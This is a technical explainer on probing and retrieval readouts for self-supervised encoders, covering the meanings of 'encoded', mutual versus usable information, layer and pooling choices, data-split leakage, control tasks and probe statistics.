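# Reading Out What Self-Supervised Encoders Represent: Trained Decoders and Nearest-Neighbour Retrieval

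## What a readout is and what "encoded" can mean

An encoder is a trained neural network that maps an input, such as an image, a sound clip or a sentence, to a vector, which is a list of usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers. This vector is called the input's embedding. Some encoders produce a set of vectors for one input, one per image patch or per word, and the set is also called an embedding. An encoder is self-supervised if its developers trained it without human labels, on a task whose answers come from the data itself. The numbers in an embedding don't come with descriptions of what they mean, so researchers need a procedure to find out what the embedding contains. They mostly either train a decoder that maps embeddings to labels, images or text, or look up which labelled examples have nearby embeddings.

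Most self-supervised encoders are trained on one of three tasks. In joint-embedding training, the network receives two altered views of the same image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar embeddings. An additional mechanism prevents it from mapping every image to the same vector. In masked prediction, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. In next-token prediction, the usual task for language models, it receives the start of a text and predicts the next word or word fragment.

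None of these tasks produces an output that describes the input in human terms. A classifier trained on labels, by contrast, has one output for "swan" and another for "goose". A joint-embedding encoder outputs a vector that, during training, only had to be close to some vectors and far from others, so its individual coordinates have no assigned meaning. Masked and next-token predictors do output something people can interpret, but it is a prediction of a missing piece of the input, and it doesn't show what information the vectors used to make it contain.

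Engineers still rely on these vectors. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder with 7 billion parameters and then froze it, leaving it unchanged. Modules added on top of it detected objects and divided scenes into regions as well as or better than specialised systems. These modules had to get all their information about an image from the frozen vectors.

### One image, two readouts

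A readout is any procedure that turns an embedding into a statement about the input or the model. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) formalize this idea in *Readout Representation*. An encoder $f$ maps an input $x$ to features $h = f(x)$, and a readout $\pi$ maps features to a signal $s$, such as a category or the whole input. Then $h$ represents $s$ exactly when $\pi(h) = s$. Under this definition, a vector represents something only relative to a chosen $\pi$, and many vectors can represent the same thing. To see how many, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the features of 64 images and then searched for an input whose features matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, they recovered the original image almost intact even when noise had moved its features to a correlation distance of 0.7 (0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated). The lower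 and middle layers of the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 behaved similarly.

Now take a photograph of a swan on a lake, and suppose an encoder turns it into a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers.

A decoder-based readout trains a map from embeddings to labels, images or text. Its simplest form is a probe, a small trained decoder whose output is a label or a number. To build one for swans, a researcher embeds a few thousand pictures already labelled "swan" or "not swan" and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

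$$p(\text{swan} \mid z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

is high for the swans and low for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The encoder stays as it was, and training sets only the 1,025 numbers in $w$ and $b$. For the new photograph the probe might output 0.97.

A retrieval-based readout finds the stored embeddings closest to $z$ and reports their labels or contents. For example, a researcher might embed a reference set of labelled pictures, compute the distance from $z$ to each embedding, and take the nearest five. If these are three swans on water, a white goose on a pond and a white sailing boat, a majority vote gives the label "swan".

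The researcher learns different things from the two methods, even though the label is the same. She trained the probe only to detect swans, so its result of 0.97 does not describe the lake. The search did not require her to choose a question in advance, and the goose and the boat suggest that the embedding may group pictures by "white thing on water" at least as much as by species. This is her interpretation, though, because the five pictures have many things in common and the search does not show which of these led to their being retrieved together.

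The two readouts tend to rank encoders alike on ordinary benchmarks. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of which satellite images to train on, scored the same frozen embeddings with linear probes and with a vote among up to 20 nearest neighbours. Encoders trained on curated subsets beat the encoder trained on the full archive on both scores. These scores are averages over whole datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence about any single vector or property.

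### Four claims

Somebody who reports that the embedding "encodes" swan may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | What it asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Some function, however complicated, recovers the property from the embedding | Any readout that succeeds on new data; a failure settles little |
| Accessible | A probe from a stated simple family recovers it | A trained probe |
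| Dominant | Differences in the property make up a large share of the distances between embeddings | Retrieval, with the caveat that a correlated property may be doing the work |
| Used | Altering the property in the embedding alters what later layers, or a system built on top, do | An intervention; neither readout alone |

Papers have often blurred these meanings of "encoded". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects studies that took a probe's success as a sign that a representation was good, or that its information was readable or extractable, and sometimes as a sign of how the model did its own task. Many of these terms were not defined.

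Presence is the easiest of the four to satisfy, and language models satisfy it almost automatically. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard decoder-only language model, the kind trained on next-token prediction, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing a parameter setting that gives the prompts different vectors. A randomly initialised model therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector, and a finite number of gradient steps does not change this.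 Billions of comparisons on six models also found no collisions.

So the last vector identifies the entire prompt, and therefore every property of the prompt. This has limited practical use, because Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same theorem and argues that, since only one answer is correct, the whole difficulty lies in computing it.

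Presence is less certain for image encoders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, and 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each take about 33,000, so some pairs of pixel arrays must share an embedding. Photographs are a minute fraction of all pixel arrays and may well keep distinct embeddings. But joint-embedding training rewards an encoder for giving two crops of one picture the same vector, and so for discarding whatever differs between them. Fine detail, such as the exact position of the swan in the frame, may therefore be absent from the embedding, though the presence of "swan" is rarely in doubt.

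A small experiment shows that a property can be accessible in a layer, and used by the network, while explaining little of the layer's variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to sort binary input vectors by two properties at once, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network made no errors on held-out data for either property. It reads both from its second-to-last layer with a linear classifier, so both are accessible there and both are used. Yet the easy property explains more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. On a plot of the leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, the points cluster by the easy property and show no clear trace of the hard one.

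The mean squared distance between two randomly drawn embeddings is twice their total variance, so the hard property accounts for roughly a twentieth of that distance. A nearest-neighbour search in that layer will therefore tend to return items that match on the easy property, and a researcher who relied on it could conclude that the network had never learned the hard one. The exact percentages may not generalise, because the network was a toy trained with labels, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

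Readouts give the least support to the claim that a model uses the information they find. A probe is trained after the encoder and separately from it, so its success shows only that the vectors correlate with the labels. Belinkov reviews experiments that removed a property from a language model's vectors by repeatedly training linear probes for it and projecting out the directions they found. Removing properties that probes had read with high accuracy sometimes had little effect on the model's own predictions. A system can also use information that no simple probe could read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, in which every step depends on the content. Such schemes are too slow for most practical purposes, and it would be surprising if training produced anything so extreme. Lampinen and colleagues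 therefore count a pattern of activity as a representation only if people can decode it reliably and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

For a frozen self-supervised encoder, whether an encoded property is used also depends on what uses the representation. This may be the encoder's own later layers, the small network that served its training task, or a product built on the embedding years later. A property that one of these doesn't use can be essential to another.

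### Why mutual information cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to replace all this with a single quantity, the amount of information an embedding holds about a property. Information theory has one. Write $Y$ for the property (swan or not), $X$ for the image and $Z = f(X)$ for its embedding. The mutual information

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

is the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The data-processing inequality states that

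$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

for every function $f$. Processing can lose information about the property and can never add any, because whatever a person could work out from $Z$ she could also work out from $X$, by computing $Z$ first. If $f$ is invertible, the same reasoning applies to the way back from $Z$ to $X$, and the two sides are equal.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, studied BERT, a language encoder trained by masked prediction. They concluded that if no two sentences share an embedding, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and no experiment is needed to establish this. They also estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages and compared this with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors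 determine which word is present, so in theory they cannot hold less information than fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 4.2% in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. If so, the experiment partly measured how easy the information was to extract, and they end by urging the field to study ease of extraction.

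Experiments with invertible encoders show that linear accuracy can rise or fall while mutual information stays fixed. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) used the top halves of images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier on the raw pixels classifies the digit correctly about 85% of the time. They then trained encoders that were invertible by construction, so mutual information could not change during training, and linear accuracy rose above the pixel baseline. When they trained another invertible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible, accuracy fell below the baseline. As a thought experiment, they also consider a PNG file, which holds everything in the picture, though a linear classifier on its compressed bits would probably do worse than one on the pixels.

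Distances are even more fragile. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix, and replace every embedding $z$ with $Az$. A linear probe can still produce the same outputs, because the weights $A^{-\top}w$ give the same output on $Az$ as $w$ gave on $z$. But the distance between two embeddings becomes $\lVert A(z_1 - z_2)\rVert$, so if $A$ stretches one coordinate a thousandfold, that coordinate will largely determine which embeddings are nearest neighbours. A nonlinear invertible map, such as lossless compression or encryption, can make both the linear probe and nearest-neighbour retrieval fail.

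Measured by mutual information, then, no embedding of the swan photograph is more informative than the photograph itself. People prefer the embedding because a simple probe or a distance works on it, and mutual information doesn't measure how well either works. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with usable information, which counts only what a stated family of predictors can exploit. Processing can increase usable information, which the paper describes as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The wording in *Data Checklist* (2024) is better. It says that the inequality still holds, because features create no new information and only make existing information more usable.

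Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier and called it "decoding from the retina". *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists distinguish decoding models, which predict a feature from neural activity, from encoding models, which predict the activity from the feature and so indicate how much of the activity's variance the feature explains. (An encoding model is an analyst's tool, unrelated to an encoder network.) A probe is a decoding model, and it can succeed on a feature that explains almost none of the activity. An encoding model comes closer to addressing the question of dominance.

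## Choosing which vectors and which data to read

So far the swan photograph has had a single vector of 1,024 numbers, but many image encoders produce far more vectors per image. A vision transformer, a common type of image encoder, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and computes a vector for each, usually along with one summary vector for the whole image. It updates all 197 vectors at every layer. A model with vectors of 1,024 numbers typically has 24 layers, so it produces 4,728 vectors for one photograph. A researcher has to decide which of these vectors to read and which pictures to train and test the readout on, and either decision can change the result.

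### Layers, backbones and projectors

Joint-embedding encoders are trained with a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the backbone. Developers apply the training loss to the projector's output and usually discard the projector after training.

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained linear probes on the backbone and projector vectors of four encoders to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Accuracy fell from 69.1% at the backbone to 61.2% at the projector for SimCLR, from 74.8% to 64.9% for DINO, from 72.6% to 62.9% for Barlow Twins, and from 72.3% to 62.2% for VICReg. These are drops of 7.9 to 10.1 points, although both vectors come from the same picture and the same trained network.

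This is probably because training directly pushes the projector to discard whatever differs between two altered views of a picture, and some labels depend on those details. Training pushes the backbone to do this only indirectly, and images decoded from both parts suggest that the backbone keeps more detail.

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by changing the training pairs. When they trained self-supervised networks on the usual pairs, two altered views of the same picture, the gap between backbone and projector was as large as 30 points. They then trained SimCLR on pairs of different pictures from the same ImageNet class, so that the training task matched the probe's task. The projector now scored much higher than the backbone on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the gap comes from a mismatch between the two tasks rather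 than an inherent defect in the projector.

The best layer also depends on the property. Bordes and colleagues rendered scenes in which they controlled the object's rotation and the lighting. A linear readout recovered rotation best from the fourth block of a SimCLR network and the spotlight's hue best from the third. Sometimes the best layer comes after the backbone. The first layer of SimCLR's projector gave the best accuracy for satellite images, for synthetic scenes of simple shapes, and for ImageNet with only 1% of the labels. A score at one layer doesn't predict the score at another. Changing one setting of SimCLR's loss changed projector accuracy a lot but left backbone accuracy almost constant.

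The last layer is also often a poor choice in encoders trained by masked prediction. Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues found that strong representations in these models are generally in the intermediate layers. When a model is trained to predict hidden pixels, its later layers may be turning abstract features back into the low-level detail needed to predict them.

A researcher who doesn't know the best layer can probe several and choose among them on validation data, a labelled set kept apart from the training and test data. If she chose on the test data, her score would be too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. She should also name the layer in her conclusion, because failing to decode colour from the projector's output with a linear probe is only weak evidence that the encoder as a whole has discarded colour.

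### One vector or all of them

The next choice is how to get from 197 vectors to one prediction. The options that need the fewest weights are to read the summary vector, called the CLS token, or to average the patch vectors. For 1,000 categories, a linear probe that reads all 196 patch vectors side by side, each with 1,024 numbers, would need about 200 million weights.

A single vector suits some encoders much better than others. DINO's training loss acts on an output computed from the CLS token, so training pushes information about the whole picture into that token. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives about a quarter of the patches and predicts the pixels of the rest. Its loss doesn't require any one vector to summarise the picture, so the evidence for "swan" may stay in the patches that show the swan. If the swan covers 20 of the 196 patches, they contribute about a tenth of the average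 of the patch vectors, and most of the rest comes from patches that show the lake.

Attentive probing addresses this by learning how much weight to give each patch. In a simple version, with $x_i$ the vector of patch $i$,

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot x_j)}, \qquad y = W \sum_i a_i x_i .$$

The query $q$ is a vector with the same dimension as the patch vectors. The larger a patch's dot product with $q$, the larger its weight $a_i$, and the weights sum to 1. The matrix $W$ transforms the weighted average, and a linear classifier takes the result $y$ as input. Training fits $q$, $W$ and the classifier together on labelled examples while the encoder stays frozen. If $q$ were zero, all patches would get equal weight and the weighted average would be a plain average. Most versions use several queries, each supplying part of $y$.

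*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) benchmarks many such probes and proposes a lighter one, which by default has 32 queries. These are some of its ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

| Encoder | Training task | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-B) | Predict hidden pixels | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| SimMIM (ViT-B) | Predict hidden pixels | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 |
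| BEiTv2 (ViT-B) | Predict codes for hidden patches | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| BYOL (ResNet-50) | Joint embedding | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| DINO (ViT-B) | Joint embedding | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| DiT (XL) | Remove noise from images | 8.3 | 32.7 | 57.0 |

Going from a linear to an attentive probe adds 7.9 points for MAE and 0.5 for DINO. MAE scores 6.6 points below BYOL with a linear probe but 0.5 above it with an attentive one, though the two also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task. Masking alone doesn't make an encoder hard to read from one vector. BEiTv2 is also trained with masking, but it predicts codes instead of pixels, and even its nearest-neighbour score is high.

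On MAE, the attentive probe can beat the linear probe even with fewer parameters. The full version has 1.4 million parameters against the linear probe's 0.8 million, but a cut-down version with little more than 200,000 still reached 70.3%, above the linear probe's 67.7%. Experiments with the same encoder also suggest that the weighting matters more than the added matrix $W$. A plain average of the patches gave 66.7%, and adding $W$ raised this to 68.0%. A single learned query without $W$ gave 71.7%, and twelve queries with $W$ gave 75.1%. The benchmark's developers also replaced one query's weights at a time with equal weights, and accuracy fell most for the queries that had concentrated on the labelled object.

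*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports linear-probe scores using the better of the CLS token and the patch average. A small MAE encoder still scored 49.8% with a linear probe and 66.4% with an attentive probe, so choosing the better single vector did not close the gap. A small DINO encoder scored 76.1% with a linear probe and 76.3% with an attentive probe.

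For questions about where something is, the researcher should read each patch separately instead of pooling. This can also reverse the ranking of encoders. The small version of Bootleg, a masked encoder that Lowe and colleagues introduce, scores 70.4% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 76.1% for DINO. But when the task is to label the regions of a scene from the patch vectors, Bootleg scores 26.6 and DINO 20.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions.

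A nearest-neighbour search has no trained part that could learn how to weight the patch vectors, so it relies entirely on the pooling the researcher picks. The choice is worth testing even between simple options. For its linear probes, *Less Is More* used validation data to choose, separately for each task, between the average and the coordinate-wise maximum of the patch vectors.

In a decoder-only language model, the vector at each position depends only on the words up to that point. An average of a sentence's vectors therefore includes some computed before the decisive word appeared, whereas the last vector can draw on the whole sentence.

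### Scaling and normalisation

The coordinates of an embedding can differ widely in scale. Standardising gives them all the same spread by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Like other invertible maps, this can change the nearest neighbours, whereas a linear probe can in principle undo it. In practice, researchers usually penalise large weights, and a probe needs a large weight to read a property from a coordinate with small values, so such properties are harder to read without standardising.

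Another common step is to divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. This helps when length reflects something irrelevant, but otherwise it loses information. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data alone, because otherwise the test examples influence the readout they are supposed to test.

### Which examples go where

A readout needs labelled examples to learn from or search among, and separate examples to test it. If several examples share a source, such as a patient, speaker, video or conversation, a random split can put that source in both sets, and the readout can then succeed by recognising the source.

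Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a speech encoder's embeddings show if a speaker is left-handed. She has 50 clips from each of 20 speakers, ten of whom are left-handed. Suppose also that the embeddings identify the speaker perfectly but contain no information about handedness. Each embedding has 20 coordinates. The embedding of a clip from speaker 7 has a 1 in coordinate 7 and zeros elsewhere, plus a little noise.

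She first splits the clips at random, with 80% for training, so each speaker has about 40 training clips and 10 test clips. The linear probe learns a positive weight for each left-handed speaker's coordinate and a negative weight for the others. A test clip by speaker 7 has its 1 in a coordinate whose weight already has the correct sign from training, so accuracy is close to 100%. Retrieval is just as accurate, because the nearest training clips are by the same speaker.

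Then she splits the clips by speaker, with 16 speakers for training and four, two of them left-handed, for testing. If speaker 17 is one of the four, coordinate 17 contains only noise in the training clips, so its weight stays near zero and the probe's output for speaker 17 is about 0.5. Apart from noise, every training clip is the same distance, $\sqrt{2}$, from speaker 17's clips, so noise alone determines which clips retrieval returns. Both readouts drop to about 50% on average, as they should for embeddings without information about handedness.

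One grouped split is a noisy test, though. If a readout gives all of a speaker's clips the same label, four random guesses will all be right one time in 16. It is better to rotate the split until every speaker has been in the test set once, and to treat the sample as 20 speakers rather than 1,000 clips. A random split is still appropriate if the question is about new clips from known speakers.

The right group to split by is sometimes a location rather than a person. One satellite archive in *Less Is More* has 302 million images of 19.3 million locations, with a median of 15 per location. In a random 80/20 split, almost every test image from a location with 15 images would have another image of the same place in the training set. Grouping by location prevents this, and grouping by larger regions may be safer still because adjacent places look alike.

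Near-duplicates, such as resized copies, consecutive shots of one scene and reposted text, cause the same problem, but without any record of a shared source. A similar overlap between training and test pictures affects attempts to reconstruct images from brain activity. Researchers can find near-duplicate images by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from an image's coarse appearance that small edits mostly leave unchanged. They can also flag pairs whose embeddings are very similar. They can then delete the extra copies or keep each set of duplicates on one side of the split.

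The second method depends on the encoder that supplies the embeddings. *Less Is More* used it to thin out a pretraining archive that was 33% open water. Open water still made up 30% of the images selected with DINOv2 embeddings, but only 12% of those selected with embeddings from an encoder built for satellite data. Searching for duplicates with the encoder under study is therefore risky. Deleting every test image that has a close neighbour in its embedding space would also delete the cases where retrieval works best. A perceptual hash or a different encoder avoids most of this problem.

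Grouping and removing duplicates don't help when two labels occur together throughout the data. Suppose half the pictures show swans, and water appears in 95% of those but only 10% of the rest. A probe that detected only water would score 92.5% on "swan" in every grouped split. The researcher can expose this by reporting accuracy separately for swans on water, swans on grass, other subjects on water and other subjects on grass, because the water detector would fail on every swan on grass.

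That failure would show what the probe had learned from these examples, but the embedding might still distinguish swans from other subjects. To find out, she would have to train a new probe on equal numbers from all four groups. This removes only the correlations she has labels for. If most of her swans are also white and most of her other subjects are not, the new probe may detect white things rather than swans.

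## Training a probe and judging its score

To train her swan probe, the researcher first runs every picture through the frozen encoder once and saves the embeddings. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, found that saving embeddings first made ImageNet probes about a thousand times faster to train, taking roughly ten minutes instead of a hundred GPU hours. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, because a probe trained on saved embeddings cannot train on altered copies of the pictures.

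She then standardises each coordinate and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid z_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction loss, averaged over the $n$ training pictures. It is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second term penalises large weights, which is a form of regularisation. Even a linear probe needs some regularisation, because it can fit random labels. If 1,025 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each have no special alignment, some choice of weights separates them perfectly under any labelling.

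The researcher trains the probe with several values of $\lambda$, perhaps from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{2}$, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the validation data. She scores the probe on the test data only after making this choice. *IConE* (2026), which evaluates a self-supervised training method on medical images, follows much of this procedure. It freezes and standardises the features, fits a logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, and averages the results over five random seeds. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The difference from ordinary accuracy matters when some classes are much more common than others. If 95% of the pictures show no swan, a probe that always predicts "not swan" has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

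A single score also depends partly on chance. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trained five probes on each of four encoders that differed only in their random seed. It averaged the five scores for each encoder and computed a confidence interval from the four averages. Treating all 20 scores as independent would have made the interval too narrow, because an encoder's seed affects the scores of all five probes trained on it.

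To compare two probes on the same test pictures, she can use McNemar's test, which considers only the pictures on which exactly one of them is right. If probe A alone is right on $n_A$ pictures and probe B alone on $n_B$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B},$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 points on 1,000 pictures. If $n_A = 30$ and $n_B = 15$, the statistic is 5.0 and the difference is significant. If $n_A = 100$ and $n_B = 85$, it is 1.2, and the same 1.5 points could easily be chance.

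In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a way to decide how many labelled examples such a comparison needs. A researcher runs a small pilot study, takes half the difference between the two scores, and uses a bound from learning theory to find the number of training examples that would keep each score within that margin. For a margin of 0.05 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, they get 40,000 examples. However, they count $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ possible probes, when 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each allow $(2^{32})^{4097}$. With that count, the same bound gives about 73 million examples. The sizes they recommended detected real differences more than 80% of the time in their case studies, so the method may still be usable as a rule of thumb, though without a theoretical guarantee.

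### Reading the embedding or learning the task

Suppose the probe scores 97% on the test pictures. The embedding may encode "swan" in a form that is easy to read, or the probe may have learned to recognise swans from whatever information the embedding retained. This is the same problem as with decoding from the retina, since a powerful enough probe could score as well on raw pixels.

Many researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones. A simple probe can do little processing of its own, so its success suggests that the encoder has already done most of it. Pimentel and colleagues argue the opposite, that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe she can find. Their argument starts from the fact that a probe's expected loss on new data, $H_q(Y \mid Z)$, can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$. It follows that

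$$I(Y;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z).$$

If half the pictures show swans, the label's entropy $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If a probe's loss is 0.3 bits per picture, the embedding holds at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a picture shows a swan. A better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises this lower bound to 0.9 bits, while a weak probe only gives a looser bound. On this view, learning the task and finding the information in the embedding are the same thing, and Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between them a "false dichotomy". For each of their own estimates, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

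The inequality is correct, but it concerns whether the property is present in the embedding, while most people who train probes want to know whether it is accessible. For language models, we can be nearly certain that the property is present before training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would provide insights about language rather than the representations. They also concede that simple probes may show whether information is arranged so that later components can easily use it. For image encoders, the property is less certain to be present, so strong probes are more informative. If a linear probe cannot find the swan's position in the frame but a large network can, the encoder has kept the position.

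In practice, the choice between simple and complex probes sometimes matters little. Belinkov mentions studies in which complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in the same order.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) looked for a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language encoder with two layers that take context into account, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence in the training and test sentences. "Swan", for example, might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout. Because the tags are random, grammar doesn't help the probe, which has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag.

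Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

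The large network gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its slight advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reduce memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

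High selectivity isn't always worth the loss in accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, although the network's selectivity was slightly negative. The representations apparently contain some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe can't extract.

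Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, rising from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

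Control tasks need something that recurs in both training and test data, as words do. Giving each photograph a random label would be useless, because no probe could predict the labels of new photographs and every probe would have a control accuracy of 50%. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea even to properties of whole sentences, but it does work where examples come in groups. In the earlier example of speech embeddings that identify the speaker but contain no information about handedness, the researcher could assign each of the 20 speakers a random "hand". With a random split, the probe would score close to 100% on both the real and the random hands. Selectivity would therefore be near zero, a sign that the probe was recognising speakers.

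Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity is higher for probes that are bad at memorising, though memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise the more damaging objection that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation, so it doesn't measure only what the probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the copy for a multilayer network, and 48.8% and 35.8% for a linear probe.

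They also tested a different kind of probe, which trains a short sequence of vectors to place before the sentence and takes the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. On the trained model, this probe had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points. On the random model, it labelled only 13.1% of the real tags correctly, barely more than the 12.6% it would get by always choosing the most common tag. The probe evidently learns little on its own, although its low selectivity had suggested that it learns a lot. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the embedding. It is useful for choosing the size of one kind of probe on one embedding, but risky for comparing different kinds of probe.

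Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping the labels but degrading the embedding, for instance by replacing each word's contextual vector with one that ignores context, then measuring how much information is lost. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controls that change the labels and controls that change the embedding are equivalent as long as they are randomised.

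### Usable information

The quantity introduced by Xu and colleagues builds the choice of probe into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest expected loss that any of its members achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

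Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives the correct label after receiving $X$, which may be an image or an embedding. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest loss without any input, when a predictor can do no better than state how common each label is. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

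If half the pictures show swans and the best linear probe has a loss of 0.15 bits, the embedding holds 0.85 bits about swans that linear probes can use. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. Under this definition, the dispute over strong and weak probes is about which $\mathcal{V}$ to choose, and the researcher has to state that choice.

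Processing can raise usable information by turning a relation that the probe family cannot express into one that it can. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the property is whether they differ. No linear probe does better than a constant answer of 50%, because each number alone is uninformative and a weighted sum cannot test whether they match. The loss is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. Now let an encoder output the product of the two numbers. The product is $-1$ exactly when they differ, so a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after encoding. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information to a message but makes it usable to an ordinary reader.

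They also prove that usable information is feasible to estimate. If the family isn't too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded, the error of an estimate from $n$ examples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate between high-dimensional variables. Training loss makes an embedding look more informative than it is, so a researcher should still compute the loss on held-out data.

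Usable information is defined using the best probe in the family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find that probe. Two embeddings can therefore have the same usable information even if finding the best probe takes a hundred labelled pictures for one and a hundred thousand for the other.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.04 bits for $p = 0.97$. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe.

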